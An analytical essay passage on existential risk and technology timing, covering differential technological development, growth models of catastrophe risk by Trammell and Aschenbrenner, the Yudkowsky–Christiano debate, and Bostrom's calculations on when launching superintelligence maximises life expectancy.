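The model's most doubtful assumption is that waiting makes the technology safer. Waiting reduces the risk only if somebody does the safety work, and some of that work may be impossible until the technology is nearly ready, just as engineers can't crash-test a car that nobody has built. If progress on safety stops while background risk continues, further waiting only adds danger. In the model, the best choice is then to launch even a very risky technology, because a civilisation that faces a constant background risk forever is certain to perish eventually. Anyone alarmed by this conclusion has a good reason to work on reducing the background risk instead. Disarmament and protection against pandemics save lives, and they also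 allow more time for safety work.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Speeding up safety work would be better still. If safety work in the illustration reduced the risk twice as fast, the best wait would fall from 30 years to about 18, and the overall chance of success would rise from 96.1 to 97.7 per cent.

This is the attraction of differential progress, which puts protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed a version of it in 2002, called "differential technological development". The EA Forum's entry on *Differential progress* explains that he offered it as an alternative to slowing down technology as a whole. In biotechnology, he wanted to increase research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible. He also wanted to promote peace, international cooperation and the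 traditions that help democracies prosper.

The idea may be much older than its name. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught besieged cities how to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, also gives vaccines and ocean travel as an example of technologies that could have arrived in a better order. If vaccines had come first, he argues, the Americas could have avoided the massive epidemics that followed the arrival of European ships. People would still have ended up with both technologies, but far fewer would have died.

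Bostrom thinks a ban on dangerous technologies would probably fail to stop any with large commercial potential, and that no ban will be completely effective. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough. For example, a little illegal production of ozone-destroying chemicals does only a little harm. But if someone builds a machine that can copy itself in the wild and consume the biosphere, a single violation could end human life.

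Sandberg's survey of past bans broadly supports this. Bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and easy to see, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly because they require rare materials and big factories. Most countries ban human reproductive cloning, which hardly anyone wants. The American government tried to restrict the export of encryption in the 1990s, but computer code crosses borders too easily. Sandberg concludes that none of the bans he examined was completely effective, and he worries most about deadly technologies that a small group could develop cheaply and out of sight.

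In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute thinks that Bostrom gives up on bans too quickly. A lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen adds that public opposition has probably prevented or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without an outright ban, by making them too expensive to develop. He is right that an imperfect ban can be useful. If a ban holds back a new biological weapon for ten years and the vaccine takes nine, the vaccine will be ready before the weapon. This makes bans a part of differential progress rather than an alternative to it.

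Bostrom would go much further when a single leak would be fatal. In a 2002 paper, he imagines that a leading laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost any object atom by atom. Designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet, a defence against them is years away, and other laboratories will soon catch up. He would first ask every country to accept regulation and monitoring, then put pressure on those that refused, and finally use force against them. He says the need to prevent humanity's destruction would override the normal prohibition on violating a country's sovereignty.

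The reasoning from the exchange rate to this conclusion is easy to follow, but a government could abuse it. Any state that wanted to bomb a rival's laboratories could claim that the research threatened the whole human race, and few outsiders could check the claim.

A great advantage of protective technology is that nobody needs to force anyone to accept it. Sandberg makes this point with the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that if many people are each able to do something harmful, one of them is likely to do it by mistake even if they all mean well. With protective technology, the same effect is helpful. If nineteen foundations wrongly decide that a universal vaccine is a waste of money, the twentieth can still pay for it.

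### Can anyone tell which technologies are protective?

The most serious objection to differential progress is that people may not know which technologies to speed up. Nielsen reports that thoughtful, well-informed people often think it is obvious whether a technology is protective or dangerous, but disagree about which it is.

A missile shield could make war more likely, even though it looks purely defensive. A country with a good shield has less to fear from retaliation, so it may be more willing to strike first, and a rival that expects this may attack before the shield is finished. Many analysts made this argument against Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme in the 1980s. Conversely, missiles that can survive an attack and destroy the attacker's cities are meant to deter anyone from starting a nuclear war, despite looking purely offensive.

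Nielsen finds similar problems with brain implants and geoengineering. Brain implants could strengthen people's minds, but they could also give companies and governments power over them. Geoengineering could limit climate change or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who planned to release the disease and vaccinate only his own side, though Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall.

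Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies that reduce risk has also held up poorly. It included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence developed early, because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and suggests that such judgements may depend on which danger people are discussing at the time. He still has some sympathy for Bostrom's view, since he thinks it at least plausible that we will need superintelligence to develop other protections.

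Inventors and officials have done no better at predicting how technology will be used. When someone asked Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, whether it would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

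Even if people could sort technologies correctly, they would still have to change the order in which those technologies arrive. The best-known crash programmes, which built the atomic bomb and put people on the Moon, probably saved a decade or more each. But Sandberg considers them bad examples, because each used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget and was motivated by national rivalry.

He prefers the example of solar power. Supporters kept investing in it as a substitute for fossil fuels when it was still far too expensive to compete. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent for every doubling of the total number shipped, and lower prices brought more sales, which lowered prices further. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), by Sandbrink and colleagues, also starts from low-emission energy and asks whether the same approach could work for synthetic biology and AI.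 This would require people to predict what a technology will do and to alter the timing of its arrival. The paper finds that each is "sometimes viable".

People can sometimes predict a technology's effects, and Sandberg gives a good account of when. Dangers are easier to predict if they come from a technology's defining feature. Physicists knew that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier if a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, as cars did, so that people can see the harm and respond with seat belts and airbags. A protective technology is more likely to work if it acts directly on the problem and builds on something that already exists.

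New forms of encryption meet most of these conditions. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the codes in use today. Cryptographers know this in advance, so they are developing codes that such a computer can't break, and organisations including Google and the American National Security Agency are racing to adopt them before the computers arrive. Another opportunity is for companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen their orders better. This would make it harder to obtain the genes of a dangerous virus, and it is difficult to see how anybody could use the screening as a weapon.

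Nielsen accepts that some technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft, obviously reduce risk. But he objects that the idea of favouring protective technologies was supposed to guide decisions about the long-run effects of new technologies, which are usually much less clear. He recommends that several independent groups assess each line of work and keep checking whether it should still count as protective.

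Both sides seem right about different technologies. Differential progress is sound advice when a specific danger is already known and somebody has an idea for countering it, and there is plenty of such work to do. Bostrom's later version of the principle also doesn't require a complete list of good and bad inventions. In *Superintelligence*, he says of a technology that it matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context", a passage quoted in the EA Forum explainer *Differential technological development*. A funder can often improve one of these without deciding whether the technology is good overall.

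But the principle is little help with things that speed up everything at once, such as faster computers or a richer economy. In 2002 Bostrom called developments that help attack and defence equally "neutral from a security perspective". General economic growth may not be neutral in this sense. It could bring the dangerous technologies before anyone is ready for them, or, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, it could lower the total risk.

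## The case that faster growth makes survival more likely

If the world is already dangerous and growth will eventually make it safe, then slow growth is a risk too, and there may be little conflict between speed and safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2019 that faster growth makes survival more likely, and published the argument in 2020 as a working paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. In his model, society divides its workers and scientists between producing goods and improving safety. As production grows, the risk of existential catastrophe rises at first, then falls once people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. A critical review, *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, concluded that the paper shouldn't change anyone's views much. Philip Trammell, the economist who supervised Aschenbrenner's work, helped the reviewers.

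Trammell and Aschenbrenner then rebuilt the argument together. In their 2024 version, the danger depends on the level of technology instead of the quantity of goods, and they treat the danger of inventing things separately. They concluded that speeding up all technology typically lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged. In their revised paper of December 2025, they find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to trade wealth against safety.

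### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose humanity must pass through a range of technology levels at which it can destroy itself, and will be safe afterwards. Suppose also that this takes 200 years at today's pace, with a 0.2 per cent risk of destruction each year. Humanity then has a 67 per cent chance of surviving. If progress is twice as fast and each level of technology is as dangerous per year as before, the period lasts 100 years and the chance of surviving rises to 82 per cent.

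The general rule is just as simple. For each level of technology, multiply the yearly hazard rate by the number of years spent there, and add up the results to get the cumulative risk, X. Then:

chance of survival = exp(−X)

Doubling the pace halves the years at every level, so it halves X.

People living through the faster crossing might still think that growth was killing them. Suppose that the first half of the range carries a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and the second half 0.3 per cent. The overall chances are the same as before, but the next hundred years look very different:

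| | Today's pace | Twice today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe in the first 100 years | 10% | 18% |
| Risk of catastrophe over the whole crossing | 33% | 18% |

Faster growth makes this century more dangerous because the world goes through the whole period of high risk within it. With slower growth, the most dangerous hundred years come later. Anyone who compares the two policies only up to the end of the century will therefore choose the wrong one.

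Halting progress is much worse than slowing it, because after a halt the hazard never ends. Going backwards doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if such setbacks happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

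All this depends on the danger eventually falling to almost nothing. If every future level of technology is at least as dangerous as today's, catastrophe is certain at any speed. The argument that faster growth shortens the time we spend in danger gives no reason to expect the danger to fall, only a reason to reach a safe level of technology sooner if there is one.

### Paying for safety

The reason to expect a safer future is that safety is a luxury good. *Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner's essay for general readers in Works in Progress, explains that poor people have to concentrate on making a living, while richer people start to care more about the environment and protecting their lives. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, but they now have a more comfortable life to lose if they die. So as people get richer, they should be willing to give up a larger share of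 their income to stay alive.

Economists have used similar reasoning to explain pollution, which often rises as a country industrialises and then falls once its people can afford cleaner air. They call this hump-shaped path an environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested a similar path for inequality. An existential risk Kuznets curve has the same shape, with the hazard rate in place of pollution.

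Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive the curve from a model in which technology, left alone, only ever makes the world more dangerous. Let A be the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x the share of it that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by doing without risky products. The hazard rate is:

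hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

The exponent α measures how quickly technology adds danger, and β measures how effectively people can reduce danger by consuming less. In the model, β must be larger than α, so people could make the world safer by holding their consumption steady and spending all the gains from growth on safety. If that didn't work, they could survive only by letting consumption fall towards zero, and the speed of growth would make no difference.

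A sensible government would keep cutting consumption until the next small cut cost as much wellbeing as it saved. At that point:

C^(1−γ) = β × hazard × value of the future

Here C is consumption, equal to A times x, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's income doubles, an extra pound does half as much good if γ is 1, and about a third as much if γ is 1.5. When γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard has to fall. If γ is 1.5, a hundredfold rise in consumption eventually goes with a hazard rate one tenth as high.

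When γ is 1 or less, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. They also let the government discount the future at any rate. It only has to value its citizens' future enough to spend more on protecting it as that future improves, so it doesn't have to be longtermist.

In their simulation, growth and the discount rate are both 2 per cent a year, and the first year is 1949, about when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible. The hazard rate climbs to about 0.1 per cent today, peaks around the middle of this century and then declines. From today, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving for good. A leap of ten years' progress would raise that by 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten dangerous years.

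If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points is worth as much as settling space seven million years sooner. The leap would also bring settlement ten years closer, which is trivial by comparison. If this model is right, Bostrom's own reasoning supports faster growth, almost entirely because it makes survival more likely.

Expecting faster growth can also make people safer now, because they have a better future to lose and so more reason to be careful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a permanent increase in wealth affects safety policy in much the same way as a proportional fall in the discount rate. Doubling a country's wealth might therefore do as much for its safety as persuading it to halve its discount rate.

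But the model requires people to give up an extraordinary share of their income for safety. With the simulation's numbers, the share of potential income that people consume eventually falls by about 1.2 per cent a year. After two centuries at that rate, they would consume only 9 per cent of what they could afford. They would still consume about five times as much as at the start, so their lives wouldn't be miserable, but no country has ever spent nine tenths of its potential income on safety.

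The decline in risk is also slow, at about 0.4 per cent a year in the long run. For humanity to last a billion years, the hazard rate has to fall to something like one in a billion. From the simulated peak, that would require potential consumption to grow by a factor of about 10³¹, which takes some 3,600 years at 2 per cent a year. Max Daniel's point about the limits to growth applies here, since no economy could get enough energy for that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these numbers to make a clear graph, and others would give a faster decline. But if growth stops at a physical limit while some hazard remains, wealth will only have delayed catastrophe. Preventing it would take something else, such as inventions that remove a danger completely. The revised paper lists faster technological solutions as one of the two ways growth lowers risk, alongside the Kuznets curve.

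Some evidence suggests that people's priorities do change with wealth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that standard economic models predict a growing preference for safety over growth, and that the data seem consistent with this. It treats this as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. That is a fair conclusion for a society that is already rich, but Aschenbrenner's argument is about becoming rich. Someone could accept both by spending more on safety now while welcoming growth that doesn't undermine it.

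### When the danger is in the experiment

All the danger discussed so far is state risk. Hurrying doesn't by itself reduce transition risk. If humanity carries out ten experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten, whether they take ten years or a thousand.

Experiments may also be more dangerous when people hurry. Two laboratories working at once might each miss a warning that one would have given the other, or a new technology might arrive before anyone understands the last one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with an exponent, ζ, on the speed of progress:

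yearly transition risk = constant × speed^ζ

Doubling the speed of experimentation multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ, but humanity spends half as many years on the same set of experiments. If ζ is 1, the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total risk doubles. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total risk.

The revised paper combines the two kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that if transition risk grows more than proportionally with speed, it can limit the safest rate of growth. But "as long as there is any state risk at all", that rate "remains positive" (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026, a post on a business blog).

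The crossing from the first example shows why. Keep the state risk of 0.2 per cent a year, and add experiments that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving at today's pace, with ζ at 2:

| Pace of progress | Length of crossing | Chance of surviving state risk | Chance of surviving the experiments | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | never ends | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Half today's | 400 years | 45% | 95% | 43% |
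| Today's | 200 years | 67% | 90% | 61% |
| Twice today's | 100 years | 82% | 82% | 67% |
| Four times today's | 50 years | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Eight times today's | 25 years | 95% | 45% | 43% |

Here the safest pace is twice today's, and going eight times as fast as today is as dangerous as going half as fast. But if the experiments were sixteen times as risky, the safest pace would be half today's, so we ought to slow down. The safest rate of growth is positive in both cases, which rules out permanent stagnation. Whether we should speed up from today's pace depends on how much of the danger is state risk and how sharply transition risk rises with speed, and nobody has good measurements of either.

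A sensible safety policy could make acceleration less dangerous than the table suggests. Monitoring waste water for new diseases protects against every risky biology experiment under way at the time, so it does more good when more experiments happen at once. In their 2024 model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once people are making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration usually lowers transition risk for standard values of γ, even if ζ is somewhat above 1. They admit that their formula exaggerates this effect, because some protections, such as protective equipment, have to be bought again for every laboratory. Before people start making sacrifices, there is no such effect, and any ζ above 1 makes acceleration more dangerous. In the simulation, people don't start until the middle of this century, although Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard this late start as an unappealing feature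 of a simple model.

Estimates differ on how much of today's danger would remain if progress stopped. One reader of Aschenbrenner's draft started from Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 19 per cent chance of man-made existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, and thought it would fall to between 0.3 and 4 per cent without the dangers that depend on further progress. A defender of the model replied that this was the wrong comparison, because most of Ord's figure comes from things people will do later in the century. If today's hazard is 1 per cent a century, the defender argued, most of it probably comes from existing nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, so halting growth might only lower it to 0.8 per cent.

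The reply is right about today's hazard, but at 0.8 per cent a century, a hundred-year pause would lower the chance of survival by less than one percentage point. If people used that time to reduce a later danger from 19 per cent to 15 per cent, the gain would far outweigh that loss. If they only waited, they would face the same danger a century later, having taken an extra risk for nothing. The value of a pause therefore depends largely on whether safety comes with growth or just with time.

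### Whether safety keeps up with growth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth is fatal. Suppose the hazard rate is A × x, where A is technology and x now represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule, however fast the economy grows. If x falls with the square of time and technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, the cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive. If technology grows faster than that, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The case for faster growth therefore depends on safety improving faster too.

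Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about advanced AI for many years, argued in 2013 that faster growth wouldn't make survival more likely. He thought that work on unsafe AI was easier to divide among many people and gained more from extra computing power. Safe AI, he thought, would need deep theories that people have to develop one step at a time, so the extra researchers a richer world could hire would help it less.

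Suppose a theory of safe AI takes forty years to develop, however many people work on it, while unsafe AI takes sixty years at today's rate of growth. The theory will be ready twenty years before unsafe AI. If growth doubles so that unsafe AI takes thirty years, the theory will be ten years late. Yudkowsky suggested imagining a world that reached our 2013 level of development in 2003. He doubted that people there would be better prepared for AI, since they would have had ten fewer years to think about it.

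Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that growth speeds up nearly everything people do on purpose, including education, science and government. It speeds up wars, accidents and resource depletion less. A faster-growing world would therefore have fewer wars before it developed advanced AI, and its leaders would have fewer emergencies to distract them. People also age at the same rate however fast the world grows, so faster progress lets each person learn more before they die. Christiano expected these effects to improve decisions in many small ways. For example, someone might delay a dangerous system, or officials might give more money to careful researchers.

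Yudkowsky asked how growth would produce these better decisions, since it would also leave less time to prepare for them. He said that history books contain a lot of "jaw-dropping stupidity". Christiano distrusted Yudkowsky's reliance on detailed scenarios, and said that anyone who had predicted the future that way in 1800 or 1900 would have reached crazy conclusions. They also disagreed about whether one AI project might suddenly improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Christiano thought this was unlikely, and that better education and discussion would help even if it happened. The debate made Yudkowsky question his conclusion, but he didn't abandon it.

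Christiano's argument is convincing about wars and distractions, which are state risks, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about research that can't be hurried. That point is weaker if AI itself can do safety research, because extra computing power then helps safety research as well as AI development. Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks current models have recently made safety research much more productive. Gan adds that nobody has measured how much a month of such research reduces the danger.

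In Gan's model, an AI company faces state risk from running its current system and transition risk from training a stronger one. Slowing down alone adds months of state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner would expect. But if the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path, what it learns makes every later system less dangerous. With numbers based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent at full speed to 8 per cent. The 8 per cent figure is based on the assumption that safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work within its limits on risk and delay.

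A pause can help even if growth generally improves safety. Gan's company delays one dangerous technology and spends the time on protection, which is a form of differential progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up everything in balance, and they accept that differential progress may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace.

A different objection is that governments may not behave sensibly as they get richer. Carl Shulman, commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argues that existential risk depends less on the level of consumption than on whether countries can solve their conflicts and understand the risks well. Countries that did both could have high consumption and very little existential risk. Otherwise, however rich they are, they may spend money on war and dangerous technology for fear of being conquered. The United States and the Soviet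 Union built up enormous nuclear arsenals while their citizens were getting richer.

Rivalry between countries is a serious problem for the comparison with pollution. A city that cleans its air gets most of the benefit itself, whereas a country that gives up a dangerous technology shares the benefit with the whole world and may fall behind its rivals. Wealth makes safety more affordable for everyone, but it also pays for faster arms races. In the model, rivalry might stop x from falling as A rises, and then the hazard would keep rising.

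Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their result about policy assumes that governments make the right trade-offs, or will eventually. They think that when the danger comes from existing technology, slower growth is safer only if policy fails badly and for a long time. Simple neglect may not be enough. In the model, a government that values survival at a tenth of what it should acts much too late but still does more to reduce the risk as it gets richer, whereas a government caught in an arms race might not.

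The present failure seems severe. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation, as well as spending on smaller disasters that also reduces the risk of larger ones. But even if the true figure were hundreds of times higher, it would still be a tiny share of the world's income.

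Safety might also become harder to achieve as the economy grows. Aschenbrenner warned in his 2020 paper that catastrophe may eventually be impossible to avoid if the danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly. According to an online *Summary* of his argument, the philosopher David Thorstad makes a related criticism: technology plausibly causes the most worrying risks, but the 2020 model attributes risk to consumption, so it gives little reason to expect those risks to fall. The later versions address the first half of this criticism by making the hazard depend on technology, but they still assume that giving up consumption can control it. That is plausible for a factory that leaks poison, since a government can close it, but much less plausible for a cheap recipe for a deadly virus, since people would still know the recipe after giving up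 income.

These points make the argument much less general than it first appears, though they don't show that growth is bad for safety. Growth is most likely to help with dangers that already exist, that money can reduce, and that governments want to reduce. A richer world can deflect asteroids, replace fossil fuels and stockpile vaccines, but growth is a doubtful remedy for weapons that rivals are racing to build. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. But they think that, even if survival is all that matters, today's safety measures often deserve support only if they are well targeted and do little to slow technological progress in general.

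### How much danger growth is worth

Other economists have studied how much risk people should accept to get richer. In a 2016 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones compared innovation to Russian roulette, because each new technology makes people richer but carries a small chance of killing everyone. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe his results, if γ is above 1, people should eventually stop developing technology, because getting richer is no longer worth the danger. How quickly they reach that point doesn't affect their chance of survival, since all the risk comes from the inventions and none from waiting.

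Jones applied the same reasoning to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). According to *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, he found that people who dislike risk should be very cautious about accepting existential danger for the sake of economic growth, and that even infinite wealth might not justify the danger. This makes sense if γ is above 1, because consumption can then add only a limited amount to anyone's wellbeing, while extinction would eliminate all of it.

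In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even a low probability of extinction from AI that could do all economically valuable work justifies large investments in safety. They also find that in some cases people would do better not to develop such AI at all. They consider current spending on AI safety vastly insufficient.

These findings are less opposed to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's than they look. In Jones's roulette model, stopping is perfectly safe, so every further invention is a gamble that people can decline. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people are already in danger and can't make themselves safe by stopping. All of them agree that richer people should give up more for survival. They disagree about how dangerous the world would be if people stopped inventing things, which is a question about nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate as much as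 about economics.

Jones also found an important exception to his caution. If AI could help people live much longer, they might reasonably accept a greater risk of extinction in exchange for a lower risk of dying from other causes.

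## The case for speed on behalf of people alive today

Someone who cares only about people already alive would seem to have no stake in settling space if those people will all die before it happens. In section IV of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom begins with that assumption. People would then lose an average of 40 years of life each to extinction, and preventing it would be one very important cause among several.

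But some people alive now might live to see space settled, if a way to stop ageing is found in time. Bostrom thought technological forecasts were so unreliable that nobody should put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of living for a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, far more than the 40 years a person might otherwise have left.

This argument assumes that extra years and resources would keep making a person's life better. Bill Gates doesn't seem to have a dramatically better life than many people with far less money, so perhaps nobody would gain much from owning a galaxy. Bostrom replies that advanced technology might offer new ways of turning resources into wellbeing, such as greater mental powers and a much longer life, and that it is far from clear that people would soon stop benefiting from more of these.

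If Bostrom is right, people alive today could miss an enormous benefit, either because humanity destroys itself or because they die of old age first. On the total view, their dying first hardly matters, because other people will enjoy the benefit instead. On a person-affecting view, it matters as much as humanity destroying itself, so speed becomes a goal alongside safety. Bostrom didn't say in 2003 how to balance the two. In his 2026 paper, he calculates the balance for one technology, superintelligence, and for a benefit that doesn't require anyone to leave Earth.

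### When a gamble lengthens life

The paper is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence on our side could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People who kept that death rate forever would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

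(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever the risk, x, is below 97 per cent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching it would raise life expectancy as long as x was below 33 per cent. These limits are so high because people alive today would otherwise live only 40 more years on average.

### How long to wait

Few people who want more caution want to wait forever, so Bostrom's next model lets the launch happen at any time. Until then, everyone has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. Meanwhile, safety work reduces the launch risk by the same proportion every year. If m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after a successful one, and p(t) the launch risk after t years, the average person can expect to live for another:

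(1 − exp(−m₀t)) / m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁ years

The first part is the time they can expect to live while waiting. The second is their chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Their life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Here s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. The table shows this launch point for different rates of progress, and the resulting wait for four starting risks.

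| Fall in risk per year | Launch once risk is down to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

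(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years instead of 31, apparently a misprint that a reader found by rerunning the formula.)

Both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch. If safety work halves the risk every year, it is worth waiting until the risk is low, which doesn't take long. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by half a percentage point, while 2.5 per cent of people die. Halving the risk would take 69 years, and by then more than four fifths of the people alive today would be dead. Long waits are best when a technology starts out extremely dangerous and becomes safer slowly but steadily. If the risk is above 97 per cent and never falls, it is best never to launch.

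Some readers complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, but he had chosen it to illustrate that even a very risky launch could raise life expectancy. A much larger figure would barely change the wait. If the risk started at 50 per cent and fell by 10 per cent a year, a lifespan of a billion years would shorten the wait by only about three months. When the possible lifespan is very long, the wait depends mainly on people's chance of surviving to enjoy it, which depends on the death rate and the pace of safety work.

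### What a longer life is worth

In the model so far, a year of life in the thirty-first century is worth as much to someone as next year. Bostrom tries changing this and two other assumptions about what people want from their lives. Each row of the next table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Wait from 20%, falling 10% a year | Wait from 50%, falling 10% a year | Wait from 50%, falling 1% a year |
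|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| People discount later years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | none |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting weakens the case for haste more than any other consideration. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. In the choice between launching now and never, the highest risk worth taking then drops from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. Even a billion years would be worth only slightly more than 33, so the prospect of a very long life can't justify a huge gamble for people who discount their own futures at this rate.

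A better quality of life after the launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people facing a 50 per cent risk that fell by 10 per cent a year should still wait about three and a half years, because a better life also means a greater loss if the launch goes wrong. Higher quality can also reverse the effect of discounting. Impatient people care less about extra centuries, which favours waiting, but they also dislike waiting for a better life to begin. If life will be twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, given the same risk.

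The last row assumes that ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining life or die immediately. He makes the value of a life rise more slowly than its length, in proportion to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. This adjustment seems too mild. Someone with that attitude would refuse the coin toss but accept the same gamble with a 39 per cent chance of immediate death, which hardly anyone in good health would do.

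On these assumptions, if a technology starts with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 21 per cent. Bostrom is right that the adjustments usually don't produce very long waits, but that also means they don't make the launch very safe.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The average person with 40 years left is a simplification, since a launch date that suits a teenager might come too late for their great-grandmother. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and every year of life counts equally, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about four months for someone with ten years left and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. People whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain, so, like older people, they should generally prefer an earlier launch.

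Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Since the old, the sick and the poor tend to favour speed, giving their interests extra weight brings the best launch date forward. The poor tend to favour speed even though poor countries have younger populations because, as Bostrom notes, people in rich countries still have more years left on average.

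Having already lived longer does not seem to make the old luckier than the young. Bostrom imagines a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to give it to the ten-year-old merely because he has lived for less time so far. If anything matters, it is the total length of each life, and the two patients are equal in that respect.

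A stronger argument for delay is that extra years add little to a life after about 70. The old would then have little to gain from superintelligence, while the young could lose the decades that matter most. Bostrom accepts that this would make the best wait significantly longer, but he thinks people find the idea attractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If people value life that highly when they are old and ill, they seem unlikely to stop valuing it at 70 if they were still youthful and healthy.

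### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

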